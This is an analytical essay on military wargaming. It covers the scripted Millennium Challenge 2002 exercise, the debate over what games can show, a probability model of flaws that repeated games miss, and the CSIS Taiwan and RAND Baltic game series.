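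Van Riper's report stayed secret for much longer. According to the National Security Archive (2024), its researcher Nate Jones requested the report in 2013 after finding an old *Army Times* article that quoted Van Riper. Five agencies reviewed it, and the Pentagon released it eleven years later with parts blacked out.

### What JFCOM wanted to test

Congress ordered JFCOM to run the exercise with live troops as well as computer simulation. It ran from 24 July to 15 August, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members at nine training grounds and 17 simulation sites. Zenko calls it the most ambitious and costly American military simulation to that date. Technicians linked 42 simulation programs that the services had built separately, so that all their ships, aircraft and troops could fight in one imaginary war.

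JFCOM wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a proposal for winning wars in weeks rather than months. Kernan named its four main ideas in his September briefing with Major General Dean Cash, his head of experimentation, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). A standing headquarters of 55 specialists would be ready before a crisis, so that a commander did not have to assemble a staff from scratch. A coordination group would connect the commander with civilian departments. "Operational net assessment" would pool intelligence about the enemy's politics, economy, society and forces, and help the staff predict how the enemy would react. The fourth idea was effects-based operations, which JFCOM had already tried out in Unified Vision.

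The designers set the game in 2007. Van Riper played a rogue commander who controlled the south of a country resembling Iran or Iraq, along with several disputed islands near a busy shipping lane. His Red team had 90 people, while the Blue team, under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, had 350. Blue wanted to secure the shipping lanes, eliminate Red's weapons of mass destruction and stop Red from dominating the region.

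Before the exercise, Kernan said that this was free play and that the opposing force had "the ability to win here". He was already stressing, before Red embarrassed him, that it was an experiment and that he expected some of the things he was testing to fail and most to work, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, a military news report. But JFCOM's analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. It did not mention dropping the concept. Anderson and Dilegge add that JFCOM's concept staff oversaw Blue, Red and the control team, so they could overrule a result that embarrassed them.

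### The opening strike

Blue's fleet was already in the Gulf when play began. A preparatory event had ended 17 days earlier, and control let Blue's ships and troops arrive during the gap without interference. Red had planned to lay mines and to fire at American ships from unidentified merchant vessels. Control refused to allow this, on the grounds that Blue could not adjust its orders before the start. The ruling protected the ships on their way in but also meant they began the game within Red's reach.

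Blue then issued eight demands, the last of which was surrender, and set a deadline of 27 July. This gave Red a good idea of when the war would start. Van Riper wrote that he tried twice to open talks, without success. The Bush administration had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive strikes against threats to America, so he decided to attack first.

He knew that Blue could intercept electronic communications, so Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier, and its control towers directed aircraft with flashing lights instead of radio. Control's intelligence staff, who were supposed to judge the game, fell into mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent will act as you would. They expected Red to switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed parts of Red's network, and gave up the idea only after detailed briefings.

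On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft in Van Riper's plan flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react. Early the next morning Red watched a second group of amphibious ships, which carry a landing force, pass through the straits. Red then fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats loaded with explosives. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences. Van Riper told Zenko it was over in five or ten minutes.

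An intelligence summary dated 15 July, which Van Riper quotes, warned Blue that groups of Red aircraft had been flying over water, apparently training to hit a valuable American ship with missiles from land and air almost simultaneously. Cash said that the control team, which could watch both sides, saw the strike coming and wondered why Blue's staff had "absolutely no idea". He thought that Bell, unlike his staff, had sensed it. Cash did not explain why Bell left his ships where they were, but Bell may have had little choice, because the ships' positions had to match those of real ships in a training area.

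### Nineteen ships or four

Zenko writes that Red sank 19 ships, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Van Riper's report contains a more careful estimate by a retired naval officer who had spent 30 years in surface ships and commanded a unit that taught damage control and firefighting. The declassified copy no longer shows his total, but he counted four amphibious ships and several major warships among the losses. He seems to have judged most of these ships out of action rather than destroyed. The report's table appears to list several ships as "destroyed" in the simulation's data, "out of action" in his opinion and "fully operational" in control's ruling.

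The expert's distinction between a ship that sinks and one that stays afloat but cannot fight matters more to the crew and the navy's budget than to the plan, because a landing ship in either condition cannot land troops that week.

Control accepted the loss of four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, control chose the number by working out the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise", so it was not an estimate of the damage the missiles would have done. In a 2024 *Washington Post* article, *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Nate Jones reports another reason, that an adjudicator said the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. But an adjudicator who believed that would have had no reason to sink any ships.

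Van Riper's report also records an error that helped him. The linked simulations did not let Blue's missiles shoot down missiles that Red had launched from aircraft. When the staff discovered this, the naval expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile and reassessed the damage. Only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, came off the list of losses. The expert favored Blue by assuming it would have stopped all of those missiles. The error therefore cannot explain the defeat by itself, though Kernan later described two other errors that the correction did not cover.

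### What control overruled

Kernan ordered the controllers to restore the rest of the fleet, and the exercise continued. The table lists the main interventions Van Riper reported and the reasons he recorded.

| Date | What control did | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Barred Red from starting any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few people to run Blue's side around the clock |
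| 27 July | Refused to let terrorists shoot down an airliner under military charter | The computer that tracked Blue's deployment could not handle a change |
| 28 July | Stopped Red's ships from moving at night | None recorded |
| 29 July | Let both sides move at night, but allowed only Blue to start a fight on land | None recorded |
| 29 July | Began sending orders to Red's chief of staff, past Van Riper | Blue had "not set conditions" for its landings |
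| 29 July | Ordered Red's air defence units to switch on their radars so that Blue could attack them | The simulation had to match live events |
| 29 July | Refused to let Red use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland | It did not fit the character of Red's commander |
| 1 August | Refused chemical weapons again | Blue's response would be too secret for this exercise |
| 3 August | Let Blue's senior adviser decide where Red's chemical weapons were | None recorded |
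| 5 August | Told Red to script a surrender on two of the four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to take them all |
| 5–9 August | Scripted the location of Red's commander each day until Blue killed him | Blue's sensors had failed to find him |

Most of the early restrictions dealt with staffing and computers. On 29 July, exercise control took over Red's side of the war. Van Riper wrote that the exercise director and Blue's senior adviser now set the main battlefield conditions, so Blue's adviser was helping to run Red. Zenko recounts that Van Riper complained to Kernan, who told him he was playing out of character. Van Riper then told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders and stepped down six days into the exercise, but stayed on as an adviser.

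Control ordered Red's surviving units to keep their radars on for 13 hours and absorb Blue's strikes. If that did not clear the way, control would turn off the remaining units in the simulation over the next two hours. Control also forbade Red to fire on the transport aircraft carrying the landing force, according to Zenko. These included the V-22, which the Marines would not field for another five years.

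Under the night rules for fighting on land, "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may", according to the message of 29 July reproduced in Van Riper's report. Zenko is therefore wrong to say that neither side could start an attack at night. JFCOM admitted in its final report that the changes caused some confusion and may have helped Blue.

Blue also received an airborne laser and other systems that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007, while Control held Red to weapons that such a country could plausibly have by that year and asked for detailed evidence of each. Blue's ships fired 117 interceptors (68 of one type and 49 of another) at Red's ballistic missiles. The navy did not expect its first 50 suitable interceptors until 2008. Van Riper calculated his surplus of 67 by allowing Blue those 50 a year early, but on the navy's schedule Blue would have had none.

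### Kernan's defence

When a reporter said that the Blue fleet had been sunk by Red, Kernan replied, "True, it was." He blamed how JFCOM had joined the live exercise to the simulation. Real ships in the landings had to stay in fixed training lanes, away from commercial traffic. The simulation copied their positions, which put the simulated fleet within sight of Red's coast. The navy would normally have kept it beyond the horizon, far enough away for its defences to work. Nobody on Kernan's staff had thought about this until Red attacked.

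The ships also could not defend themselves properly. The navy's simulation program had been written for war on the open sea, and in a crowded gulf the simulated ships fired at airliners and merchant vessels, so technicians switched that part of the defences off.

These are serious objections to the count of 19 ships. JFCOM had in effect cut some of Blue's chances of interception to zero. The expert who took *Antietam* off the list had allowed for only one type of missile and had not moved the fleet further out. The crowded water was partly a software fault, but a real captain in the Gulf would also have airliners and fishing boats around him, and would hesitate to let a computer fire at everything that came close. Nobody knows how many ships would have survived with working defences, a proper distance and a cautious captain.

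Kernan argued more broadly that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. He said that troops in an exercise practise what they already do and are measured by their commanders against a known standard, while the organisers of an experiment test a hypothesis about how troops might fight in future and have to make sure that the situations they need to test arise. In his view, Van Riper could think as he liked but could not have unlimited freedom of action.

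The distinction is reasonable and justifies some of what control did. If JFCOM wanted to know how quickly a headquarters could plan a raid, somebody had to give it a target. Kernan said openly that control had forced one raid because the events leading up to it would have taken too long, and that he was interested in how Bell planned it, not in whether Bell won. But an experimenter can set the starting conditions without fixing the result. When control arranged for Blue to find and kill Red's commander, it decided part of what JFCOM was supposed to be testing.

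Kernan's most persuasive argument was about the schedule. With American forces fighting in Afghanistan, he had the large C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red had put a lasting chemical agent on the landing zone, a real commander would have waited for it to disperse or landed somewhere else. Kernan did not have time to wait, and the available training areas offered no other place to land, so control told Van Riper he could not use chemical weapons.

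He also pointed out that Van Riper had not wanted to know about such constraints. Van Riper confirmed in his report that he had disconnected his computer from control and from Blue's data so that no one could accuse him of exploiting inside knowledge. That was good practice for a Red leader, but it meant that he planned his moves without knowing how much of the live exercise they might disrupt.

### Comparing the reasons with the dates

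Control restored the fleet, silenced Red's air defences and protected the transports because of the live landings. The messages of 29 July support this. In one, a controller wrote that the staff had spent most of the day trying to "set conditions" for a real-world event that was driving the simulation. According to Van Riper's report, Blue transports flew the following night.

The landings explain what happened in August less well. Some live training continued, but a shortage of C-17s does not explain why Red had to give up two islands on 5 August, or why control revealed where Red's commander was. Both times, control removed a difficulty that Blue had run into.

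JFCOM also gave three different reasons for refusing to allow chemical weapons. On 29 July the exercise director said they did not suit the commander's character. On 1 August control said Blue's response would involve secrets above the exercise's classification. In September Kernan cited the landing zone and the 36 hours. All three could be true, but Van Riper disputed the first. He said the specialists who created the character had made the commander clearly willing to use chemical weapons if Blue's ground forces attacked the mainland. Cash maintained that Van Riper had not played the character his staff had created. Either man could have settled this by producing the written description of the character, which the two sides should have agreed on before play began.

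Kernan said afterwards that he would rather test most concepts in simulation, where a staff can stop, change something and try again without wasting the troops' time. Anderson and Dilegge draw the same lesson more bluntly, as a rule never to mix a wargame, an experiment and a live exercise. They also say that Van Riper led a thinking, adaptive Red team in a rehearsal before the main event. They believe the rehearsal's results should have alarmed JFCOM, which ignored them.

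### What JFCOM claimed afterwards

The *Army Times* article of August 2002, part of which survives in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), reported Van Riper's charge that JFCOM had rigged the game to make its concepts appear valid. JFCOM's spokesman, Captain John Carman, replied that the exercise had properly validated the major concepts. Kernan's deputy, Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, denied that anyone had rigged it.

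A month later Kernan claimed much less. He sent only two of his four main ideas to the council that approves military requirements. These were the standing headquarters and the group that linked it with civilian departments. He said that effects-based operations "ain't ready yet" and that the staff did not have the tools for operational net assessment.

Kernan's choice fits the evidence better than his spokesman's claim. The two ideas he approved concern how Americans organise themselves and talk to each other, which a staff can test even when the enemy follows a script. The standing headquarters had a real trial before play began. The army corps that was due to lead Blue left for Afghanistan in June, and the 55 specialists had less than two weeks to prepare another. Kernan was also enthusiastic about a communications system that kept the commander in touch with more than 400 planners and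 subordinate commanders while he flew across the country, losing contact for only about 15 minutes. Red's decisions did not affect that result, though an enemy free to jam the system might have made the gap longer.

The two ideas he held back depended on predicting an enemy, so the scripting did more damage to the tests of them. Bell cited a planned special forces raid on a terrorist group as proof that operational net assessment worked. Van Riper wrote in his report that the information came straight from the control team's special operations cell. Staff later worked backwards to connect it with the assessment's database. In September Cash described how a similar analysis had persuaded Bell to target two individuals instead of using a much larger conventional force. If Cash meant the same raid, his account shows that Bell was willing to take the advice, but not that the assessment could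 have found the targets.

In Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, Lieutenant General William Hobbins, the head of Blue's air and space forces, reported that stealth aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences. The aircraft may be as good as he thought, but the exercise could not establish this because control had ordered at least some of those defences to switch on their radars and wait for Blue's strikes.

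Control also ruled in Blue's favour after a doubtful attack on a chemical weapons store. Blue bombed the site on 5 August to avoid further casualties among its troops, and according to Van Riper, the control team ruled that the bombing was completely effective and hurt nobody. But Kernan and Cash, describing what may be the same attack, said that a strike on a chemical or biological target would have spread the contents and killed civilians, and Cash thought control should never have allowed it. If both accounts refer to one event, JFCOM noticed an important flaw in Blue's intelligence and removed its consequences from the game.

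JFCOM's final report was franker than anybody had been in public. According to Zenko, it said that control had limited Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this "ensured a blue team operational victory". Jones points out that the same report called the exercise a "major milestone" and the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". But JFCOM had a strong interest in denying that the exercise was scripted, so its admission is better evidence of scripting than Van Riper's complaint.

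Kernan had told reporters that his staff "did not preconceive anything". He may have been right about the start of the exercise. Van Riper himself said the result was fixed by 31 July, a week after play began, and the messages of 29 July read like the work of tired people trying to meet a schedule. "Rigged" suggests a plan to cheat from the beginning, and the evidence for that is weak. But if control improvised the result to save the timetable, the exercise was no better as a test than if control had planned the result in advance.

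The *Report of the DSB Board Task Force on Joint Experimentation* describes an external review of the exercise by the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, which held several sessions between November 2002 and March 2003. Van Riper's own report could not inform public debate at the time, though he told Jones that the Pentagon could have released it the next day with the same passages blacked out.

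### What the strike, the replay and the ending showed

The opening strike exposed a real weakness in Blue's staff. They did not expect an attack, even though they had a summary describing Red's training, could have noticed a rehearsal and had set the deadline themselves. They made this mistake before Red fired the first missile, so it does not depend on where the simulated ships were or whether their defences worked. Cash, whose department had developed the concepts, agreed that operational net assessment had "obviously" failed.

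The strike is much weaker evidence about losses at sea. To learn how many ships such an attack might sink, JFCOM would have had to repeat it with the fleet further from shore and its defences working, and then vary both conditions. It could have done this in simulation, without troops. But Blue's plan could have failed with far fewer than 19 ships lost. Control had set four as the number of ships Blue could lose and still carry on, partly to match the live exercise, but the figure suggests that Blue had few ships to spare.

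Van Riper was right that a weaker enemy could exploit American habits, but his strike did not predict the war in Iraq. Iraq did not attack the American fleet in this way, and Baghdad fell within three weeks. The cheap weapons that later caused so much trouble were mostly roadside bombs, which insurgents used after American troops had won the conventional war. Some later accounts do treat the strike as a forecast. The National Security Archive, quoting Jones, says the report's findings foreshadowed the challenges American forces met in Iraq from 2003. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had asked Kernan which lessons from the exercise he should apply there.

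The replay showed little about the plan. According to Zenko, Blue applied the lessons of the first attack and fended off Red's later ones. But by then Blue knew how Red fought, the night rules soon favoured Blue, and Van Riper lost control of his forces about two days after the strike. Bell does seem to have learnt from the defeat. He told Zenko that Van Riper had done exactly what he was supposed to do, and in later commands Bell set up at least 20 red teams.

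Control scripted the ending, so Blue's victory cannot show whether rapid decisive operations would work. Blue's difficulties are more informative. By Van Riper's count, Blue took 23 days to bring in enough forces and begin its offensive, and Red still held the southern mainland at the end. Even with control's help, Blue could not find Red's commander or gather enough strength to attack four islands.

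Even these failures do not necessarily count against the concept. Van Riper offered three explanations for the shortage of force at the islands. The designers might have made Red too strong, operational net assessment might have failed to show Blue where to concentrate its attacks, or the simulation might have left alive Red units that Blue should already have destroyed. Only the second would have counted against the concept. JFCOM could have tested the other two by comparing Red's strength with that of a real regional power and checking the simulation's record of earlier battles. But once Red's garrisons had surrendered on orders, the staff could finish the exercise without finding out which explanation was right.

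## What the result of a game shows about the plan

A staff can avoid the mistakes of Millennium Challenge by letting Red play freely, barring control from restoring losses, and having an outsider keep the log. It still has to decide how much the result should change its opinion of the plan.

In his 2006 essay on what can be learned from wargames, Rubel counts knowledge as valid if it matches the world closely enough to help somebody solve a problem. A game can produce such knowledge, but it can also produce what he calls "valid-looking garbage", and a sponsor may be unable to tell the two apart.

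### Tracing a result back to its causes

Rubel describes the knowledge gained from games as "indicative". A game can show that one event might lead to another, but not how often it would. He suggests that analysts treat a finished game as artificial military history and study it as the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz studied campaigns. They would establish what happened, trace each effect to its cause, and then judge whether the commander chose suitable means.

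Clausewitz allowed critics of a real battle to treat the outcome as evidence about whatever they could not explain, since a real defeat may have causes that nobody has identified. Analysts of a game cannot do this, because the game contains only what its designers, players and umpires put into it. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small Red force crushed a larger Blue fleet after rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about three in ten thousand. A Blue player rightly complained that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game", since the result taught the analysts nothing about fleets.

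Other errors are harder to spot. In 2000 the college ran a large game about whether computer networks could help commanders make decisions faster. In the scenario, war was about to break out, and Control had a few experts play the national government. The game's directors pressed the experts to decide quickly. They did, which allowed the Blue commanders to strike first and win overwhelmingly. In its report, the college praised the speed of command that networks had made possible. Rubel, who watched the game, thinks the government was too unrealistic to support this conclusion. A real president might have taken a week to approve a first strike, and a faster network would not have shortened the delay.

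Analysts can also ignore a result that is true. Rubel calls results "whispers" when they are easy to dismiss because they are faint or threaten somebody's plan. His main example is the question about an American ambush at Midway. He wants the head of the sponsoring organisation to hear the results directly from the gamers, before the head's staff can tone them down.

Rubel (2014) wrote in *Wargaming for Innovation* that games cannot validate concepts. He also found it hard to think of a recent game that anybody had declared a failure. If sponsors call every game a success, an outsider cannot use that label to judge the plan.

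### Whether a game counts as evidence

A large military organisation once built a system that combined the results of many games and gave more weight to findings that appeared more often. Rubel objects that the system really collected the comments of senior guests. The same people attended one game after another, so a retired admiral who repeated an opinion at five games produced what looked like five findings.

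Even real game results can mislead when analysts add them up. Rubel imagines two games in which Red sinks several ships of the same class. The first tests the ships' defences, while the second tests how headquarters handles bad news, so its umpires sink some ships to create it. An analyst who added the losses together would attribute to the ships a weakness that the umpires had partly invented. Rubel would rather combine games by putting different discoveries side by side, such as confused arrangements for air support in one game and a weapon shortage in another.

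In *Wargames & the Scientific Method* (2017), Murphy, a US Air Force officer with a doctorate in mathematics, thinks a wargame can provide evidence even though it differs from the situation it represents. He points out that social scientists compare cases from different times and cultures, and that psychologists learn from people in artificial settings. If such differences made evidence worthless, both would have to give up much of their work. He suspects that critics of wargames expect proof, which no experiment provides. He prefers the approach of the statistician Ronald Fisher, who reported how strongly his data counted for or against a claim and combined that with other evidence, instead of applying a fixed threshold.

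Murphy is right in principle, and Rubel is right about the cases he describes. A result is evidence for a claim to the extent that it would probably have been different if the claim were false. If umpires sink ships to generate reports, the ships go down whether their defences are good or bad, so the losses are not evidence about the defences. Losses are some evidence of weak defences if Red had to find its own way past them. An analyst can use this test to decide whether to count each finding.

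Other writers think a game is valuable for what its players come to understand. The preprint *Might Wargaming be Another Instance* (2024) treats wargames as immersive thought experiments, in which people use what they already know to understand a contest from the inside. On this view, players can work out consequences that nobody had noticed, as Blue's commander did when he ran out of frigates in the blockade, but they cannot discover a fact that none of them knows and the rulebook doesn't contain, such as what real shipping agents would charge for a two-day delay.

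Small Wars Journal's *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* suggests checking a game by using it to replay a battle whose outcome is known. A game that gets Midway badly wrong is a poor guide to the next naval war. Reproducing the battle accurately justifies some trust in the game but, as the article acknowledges, does not confirm each of its simplifying assumptions. For example, a designer may have made bombs too accurate and ships too tough, and the two errors may cancel out for the ships of 1942 but not for modern ones.

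### How much confidence an undefeated plan deserves

Let *p* be the chance that one game exposes a given flaw in the plan. If the games are independent, the chance that none of *n* games exposes it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10 per cent, the chance that the flaw stays hidden is 90 per cent after one game and about 8 per cent after 24.

That looks like a good reason to play 24 games, but the games may not be independent, because players can overlook the same things and designers can leave the same part of the world out of every game. Let *q* be the chance of a shared blind spot, meaning that nobody in the whole series could find the flaw however often they played. Then there are two ways to miss it. Either the blind spot exists, or it does not and all *n* games miss the flaw anyway:

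P(all miss) = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Running more games shrinks the second term, but the total never falls below *q*. With *q* at 30 per cent, a series of 24 games still misses the flaw about 36 per cent of the time.

Suppose 100 plans have a serious flaw, 100 are sound, and a sound plan never loses. After 24 games each, all the sound plans and about 36 of the flawed ones would be undefeated. An undefeated plan would therefore have about a 26 per cent chance of being flawed (36 out of 136). The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of games.

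| Games played | All miss the flaw, no shared blind spot | All miss the flaw, 30% chance of a shared blind spot | Share of undefeated plans that are flawed, with that blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 93% | 48% |
| 5 | 59% | 71% | 42% |
| 10 | 35% | 54% | 35% |
| 24 | 8% | 36% | 26% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 30% | 23% |

If a staff starts out thinking its plan has a 50 per cent chance of being flawed, one victory of this kind should lower that estimate only to 48 per cent. If Red has time, knowledge and a free hand, and so has a 70 per cent chance of exposing the flaw, one game is about as informative as eleven of the weaker ones, leaving aside blind spots.

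Using different players also improves the chance of finding the flaw. Two groups with unrelated blind spots, playing 12 games each, would both miss it about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for one group playing all 24. A staff that can run only a few more games should therefore recruit players unlike those who have already played.

Nobody knows *p* or *q* for a real game. A staff could estimate *p* by planting a flaw, for instance by quietly halving the fuel on the blockade's supply ship, and counting how many of ten Red teams exploit it. If three do, *p* is around 30 per cent for a flaw of that sort. The staff would learn little about *q*, though, because it could only plant a flaw it had already thought of.

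A plan usually has several flaws, and some are easier to find than others. If *p* is 50 per cent for one flaw and 2 per cent for another, five games have a 3 per cent chance of missing the first and a 90 per cent chance of missing the second. Staff who repair the flaws they find and then win several games in a row may think they have fixed the plan, when they have only removed the flaws their players were good at finding.

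### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

Few organisations play the same game more than two or three times. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe a game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 that they ran 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

Cancian and colleagues followed the approach of Jon Compton, an analyst in the US defence secretary's office, who wants designers to base their rules on evidence and have small groups play repeatedly. Peter Perla and others instead think that games raise questions that people then have to answer through exercises and mathematical analysis. Ed McGrady, another wargamer, thinks games work best as a way of telling stories. Cancian and colleagues reply that each kind of game has its uses, and that problems arise when people use a teaching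 game for analysis.

The team based its rules on past landings, such as those in Normandy and the Falklands, and on published data about weapons. It used the same rules in every run, so an umpire's mood could not affect the results. The team played the first three runs with the assumptions it considered most likely, then changed some of those assumptions.

| Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| The most likely ones | Two clear Chinese defeats and one stalemate that was going against China |
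| The same, except that a common American long-range missile cannot hit ships | One clear Chinese defeat and two stalemates going against China |
| Several changes that help China | Anything from a clear Chinese defeat to a stalemate going China's way |
| Several changes that help the defenders | Two quick Chinese defeats |
| The United States stays out | China takes Taipei after ten weeks |
| Japan bars American forces from its bases, and American bombers are out of action | China wins |

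The defenders usually kept Taiwan independent but suffered heavy losses. In each of the three runs with the most likely assumptions, the United States lost two aircraft carriers, between 7 and 20 other large surface warships, and between 168 and 372 aircraft. China lost at least 90 per cent of its landing fleet.

The share of runs that China won depends on which cases the team chose to play, so it should not be treated as China's chance of winning a real war. The team designed the last case in the table to find out what it would take for China to win against American intervention. It also ran far more games with assumptions that helped China than with ones that helped the defenders, to test whether the early results would hold. The published counts are also unreliable. Cancian and colleagues give the number of games with assumptions favouring China as both 19 and 18, and the outcomes they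 list for those games add up to only 15.

The runs are much more useful for showing which assumptions matter, which an official can act on without believing any particular forecast. China failed to conquer Taiwan as long as the Taiwanese resisted, the Americans joined the fighting within days and had enough long-range anti-ship missiles, and Japan let them use their bases there. Better American pilots made little difference in the runs that tried them, because China destroyed most of the aircraft on the ground.

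Repeating a game also separates the effects of the players' choices from those of the situation they faced. In the games with assumptions that favoured China, American aircraft losses ranged from 90 to 774. Cancian and colleagues attribute most of that range to strategy, because some teams rushed aircraft to bases close to Taiwan and lost many there. A staff that had played once would have had only one loss figure and would not have known that a more cautious commander could have kept losses down.

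But if a rule is wrong, every run repeats the error. The team assumed that each interceptor had a 70 per cent chance of stopping a missile. Ships fired two interceptors at each missile, which raised the chance to 91 per cent (1 − 0.3²). After several such attempts, only about 6 or 7 per cent of cruise missiles hit their targets. In real attacks since 1967 on warships that were alert and defended, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27 per cent. Weapons often perform worse in war than in trials. One American air-to-air missile hit 71 per cent of the time in tests before the Vietnam War, but only 9 per cent of the time in combat.

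The team knew this and tried some runs in which a quarter of anti-ship missiles hit. Surprisingly, the change helped the American side, because China had far more ships within reach of missiles. The team could not have learned this by replaying the game under the original rules.

The whole series had some limits. The players did not decide whether to use nuclear weapons, most runs stopped after three or four weeks of fighting, and every run began with an invasion. The Stimson Center's *Is a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan the Most Likely Scenario?* (2023) suggests that invasion may be Beijing's least preferred option and that it could turn to economic pressure or a blockade instead. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2025) later partly addressed this problem in *Lights Out?*, which used 26 games about a blockade.

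Other designers have also reached different answers about the invasion itself. According to The National Interest's *U.S.-China War over Taiwan*, games run by the American armed forces tend to end in bitter defeat. The public cannot inspect those games, so it is hard to say who is right. When two designs produce such different results, another run of either would settle very little, and the designers would learn more by comparing their rules.

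### The Baltic games

In 2014 and 2015, RAND ran wargames in which military and civilian experts played out a Russian invasion of Estonia and Latvia. David Shlapak and Michael Johnson reported in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2016) that Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours in every game. They estimated that about seven NATO brigades, three of them with heavy armour, could prevent such a rapid defeat.

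Red's plan went undefeated here, so the formula for missed flaws applies to the attacker. Many Blue players looked for a way to hold out with the forces NATO then had, and none found one. This is fairly strong evidence, because much of the problem was distance. The capitals are close to the Russian border, and NATO's armoured units were far away. But the games also depended on an assumption about how well the Russian army would fight, and in Ukraine in 2022 it fought worse than many Western analysts had expected. If RAND's designers and players overrated it too, they would have done so in every game.

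### Changing one thing at a time

Most runs of the Taiwan games changed several assumptions at once, so it is often hard to tell which one changed the outcome. In an experimental wargame, researchers give many groups the same situation with one detail changed and compare what they do. Cancian and colleagues cite the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, who varied whether an enemy shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft, and what happened to the pilot. His players generally showed more restraint when a drone was shot down.

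Such experiments need many groups. People in the same group influence each other, so 100 players in 20 groups provide 20 observations, not 100. Suppose seven groups out of ten retaliate after losing a pilot and three out of ten after losing a drone. If the pilot made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large about 18 per cent of the time. With the same proportions in 40 groups of each kind, chance would do so less than once in a thousand. Researchers therefore keep the games short and often use students or junior officers. (Language models can play hundreds of games at little cost, which is one reason for the interest in using them.)

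Assigning groups at random to different versions of a game is a good way to find out whether a detail changed what those players did. This is useful if a plan depends on how a government would react to losing a drone. It doesn't show that ministers would behave like the players, or that the rest of the plan would work. Random assignment also won't remove a false belief about the enemy that every group starts with.

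### Forecasts and what happened next

The best test of whether games are informative would be to compare them with real events. The best-known record comes from the Naval War College between the world wars. Many American officers wanted to answer a Japanese attack by sending the fleet straight from Hawaii to relieve the Philippines. According to Rubel, games in the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly showed that the navy would first need bases in the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands. Supporters of the direct route resisted this conclusion until the mid-1930s. In 1944 American forces took bases in the Marshalls and the Marianas before they landed in the Philippines.

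The games were right about the need to advance through the islands, which depended on fuel, repairs and the distance from Hawaii to Manila rather than on guesses about what an admiral in Tokyo would think. The players did less well with the kamikaze attacks, which depended on what the enemy was willing to do. The war was also not a fully independent test of the games, because officers who had played them helped to plan the campaign. The navy advanced through the islands partly because it had learned to do so at Newport. As Rubel points out, the games could not prescribe that strategy, and officers with authority had to decide to accept it.

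Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a team at the Marine Corps University in Virginia played out the invasion in a game that closely matched the start of the war. In both, Russian forces advanced along several routes but did not take Kyiv in the first days. This result was important because many Western officials had expected the city to fall almost immediately. But the game covered only the opening of the war, so the players could not have learned from it that Russia would withdraw from the Kyiv region within six weeks. The organisers also described the game, in War on the Rocks, about a week after the invasion, when they already knew how the first week had gone. Even honest writers tend to remember the parts that fit what they know happened.

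The following year, a plan rehearsed in a series of games had a worse result. The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that American, British and Ukrainian officers had held eight major tabletop wargames to plan Ukraine's summer counteroffensive. According to the newspaper, American simulations suggested that in the best case Ukrainian troops could reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days and cut off the Russian forces in the south. They also suggested losses of perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of soldiers and equipment. The offensive began in June and met deep minefields and constant drone surveillance. After several months, Ukraine had advanced only about 12 miles on its main route.

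This was a serious miss, but it isn't a clean test of the games. American planners had wanted an earlier start and a single concentrated attack, while Ukraine began later and divided its forces among three directions. The Americans could therefore argue that Ukraine never carried out the plan they had tested. The Ukrainians could answer that a concentrated attack would only have lost more men in the same minefields, and that their allies had never fought a war under so many drones. Both arguments are plausible, and one failed offensive isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

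Almost any failed forecast will lead to disputes like this, because some condition of the game will always differ from the real event. Organisers can limit the excuses by writing down, before play, both their claims and the conditions the forecast depends on. If the American officers had recorded that their forecast of 60 to 90 days depended on an attack by a certain date with a certain number of brigades on one route, everyone would have known in June that it no longer applied.

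### The games that people remember

A few striking cases cannot show how accurate games usually are. If organisations play 100 games, and each has a 10 per cent chance of resembling later events by luck, about ten will seem to have predicted them. Historians and journalists will write about those ten and leave the other 90 in the archives. The Naval War College also had its students play wars against Britain in those years, but nobody cites those games as forecasts because the war never came. The same caution applies to emergency exercises, such as Hurricane Pam, that resembled later disasters.

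Professional wargamers say their games do not predict events, which is sensible advice to a sponsor. But it also protects their reputation, because a game that matches events becomes a famous success, while a mismatch can be excused on the grounds that the game was never meant as a forecast. A fair record of how often games match events would include every game in a series, including those nobody found interesting afterwards. Much military gaming is secret, so an archive that opens its files after ten or twenty years may be the best outsiders can hope for.

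Even a complete record would not show whether every warning was right, because some warnings lead a staff to cancel the plan. If a staff loses a landing in a game and cancels the real one, nobody will see whether it would have failed. The famous warnings are mostly ones that leaders ignored, such as the Sigma games on Vietnam, so a reader could easily conclude that leaders never listen. False alarms are hard to detect for the same reason. A staff that abandons a good plan because of a bad ruling will probably never find out, and may believe that the game prevented a defeat.

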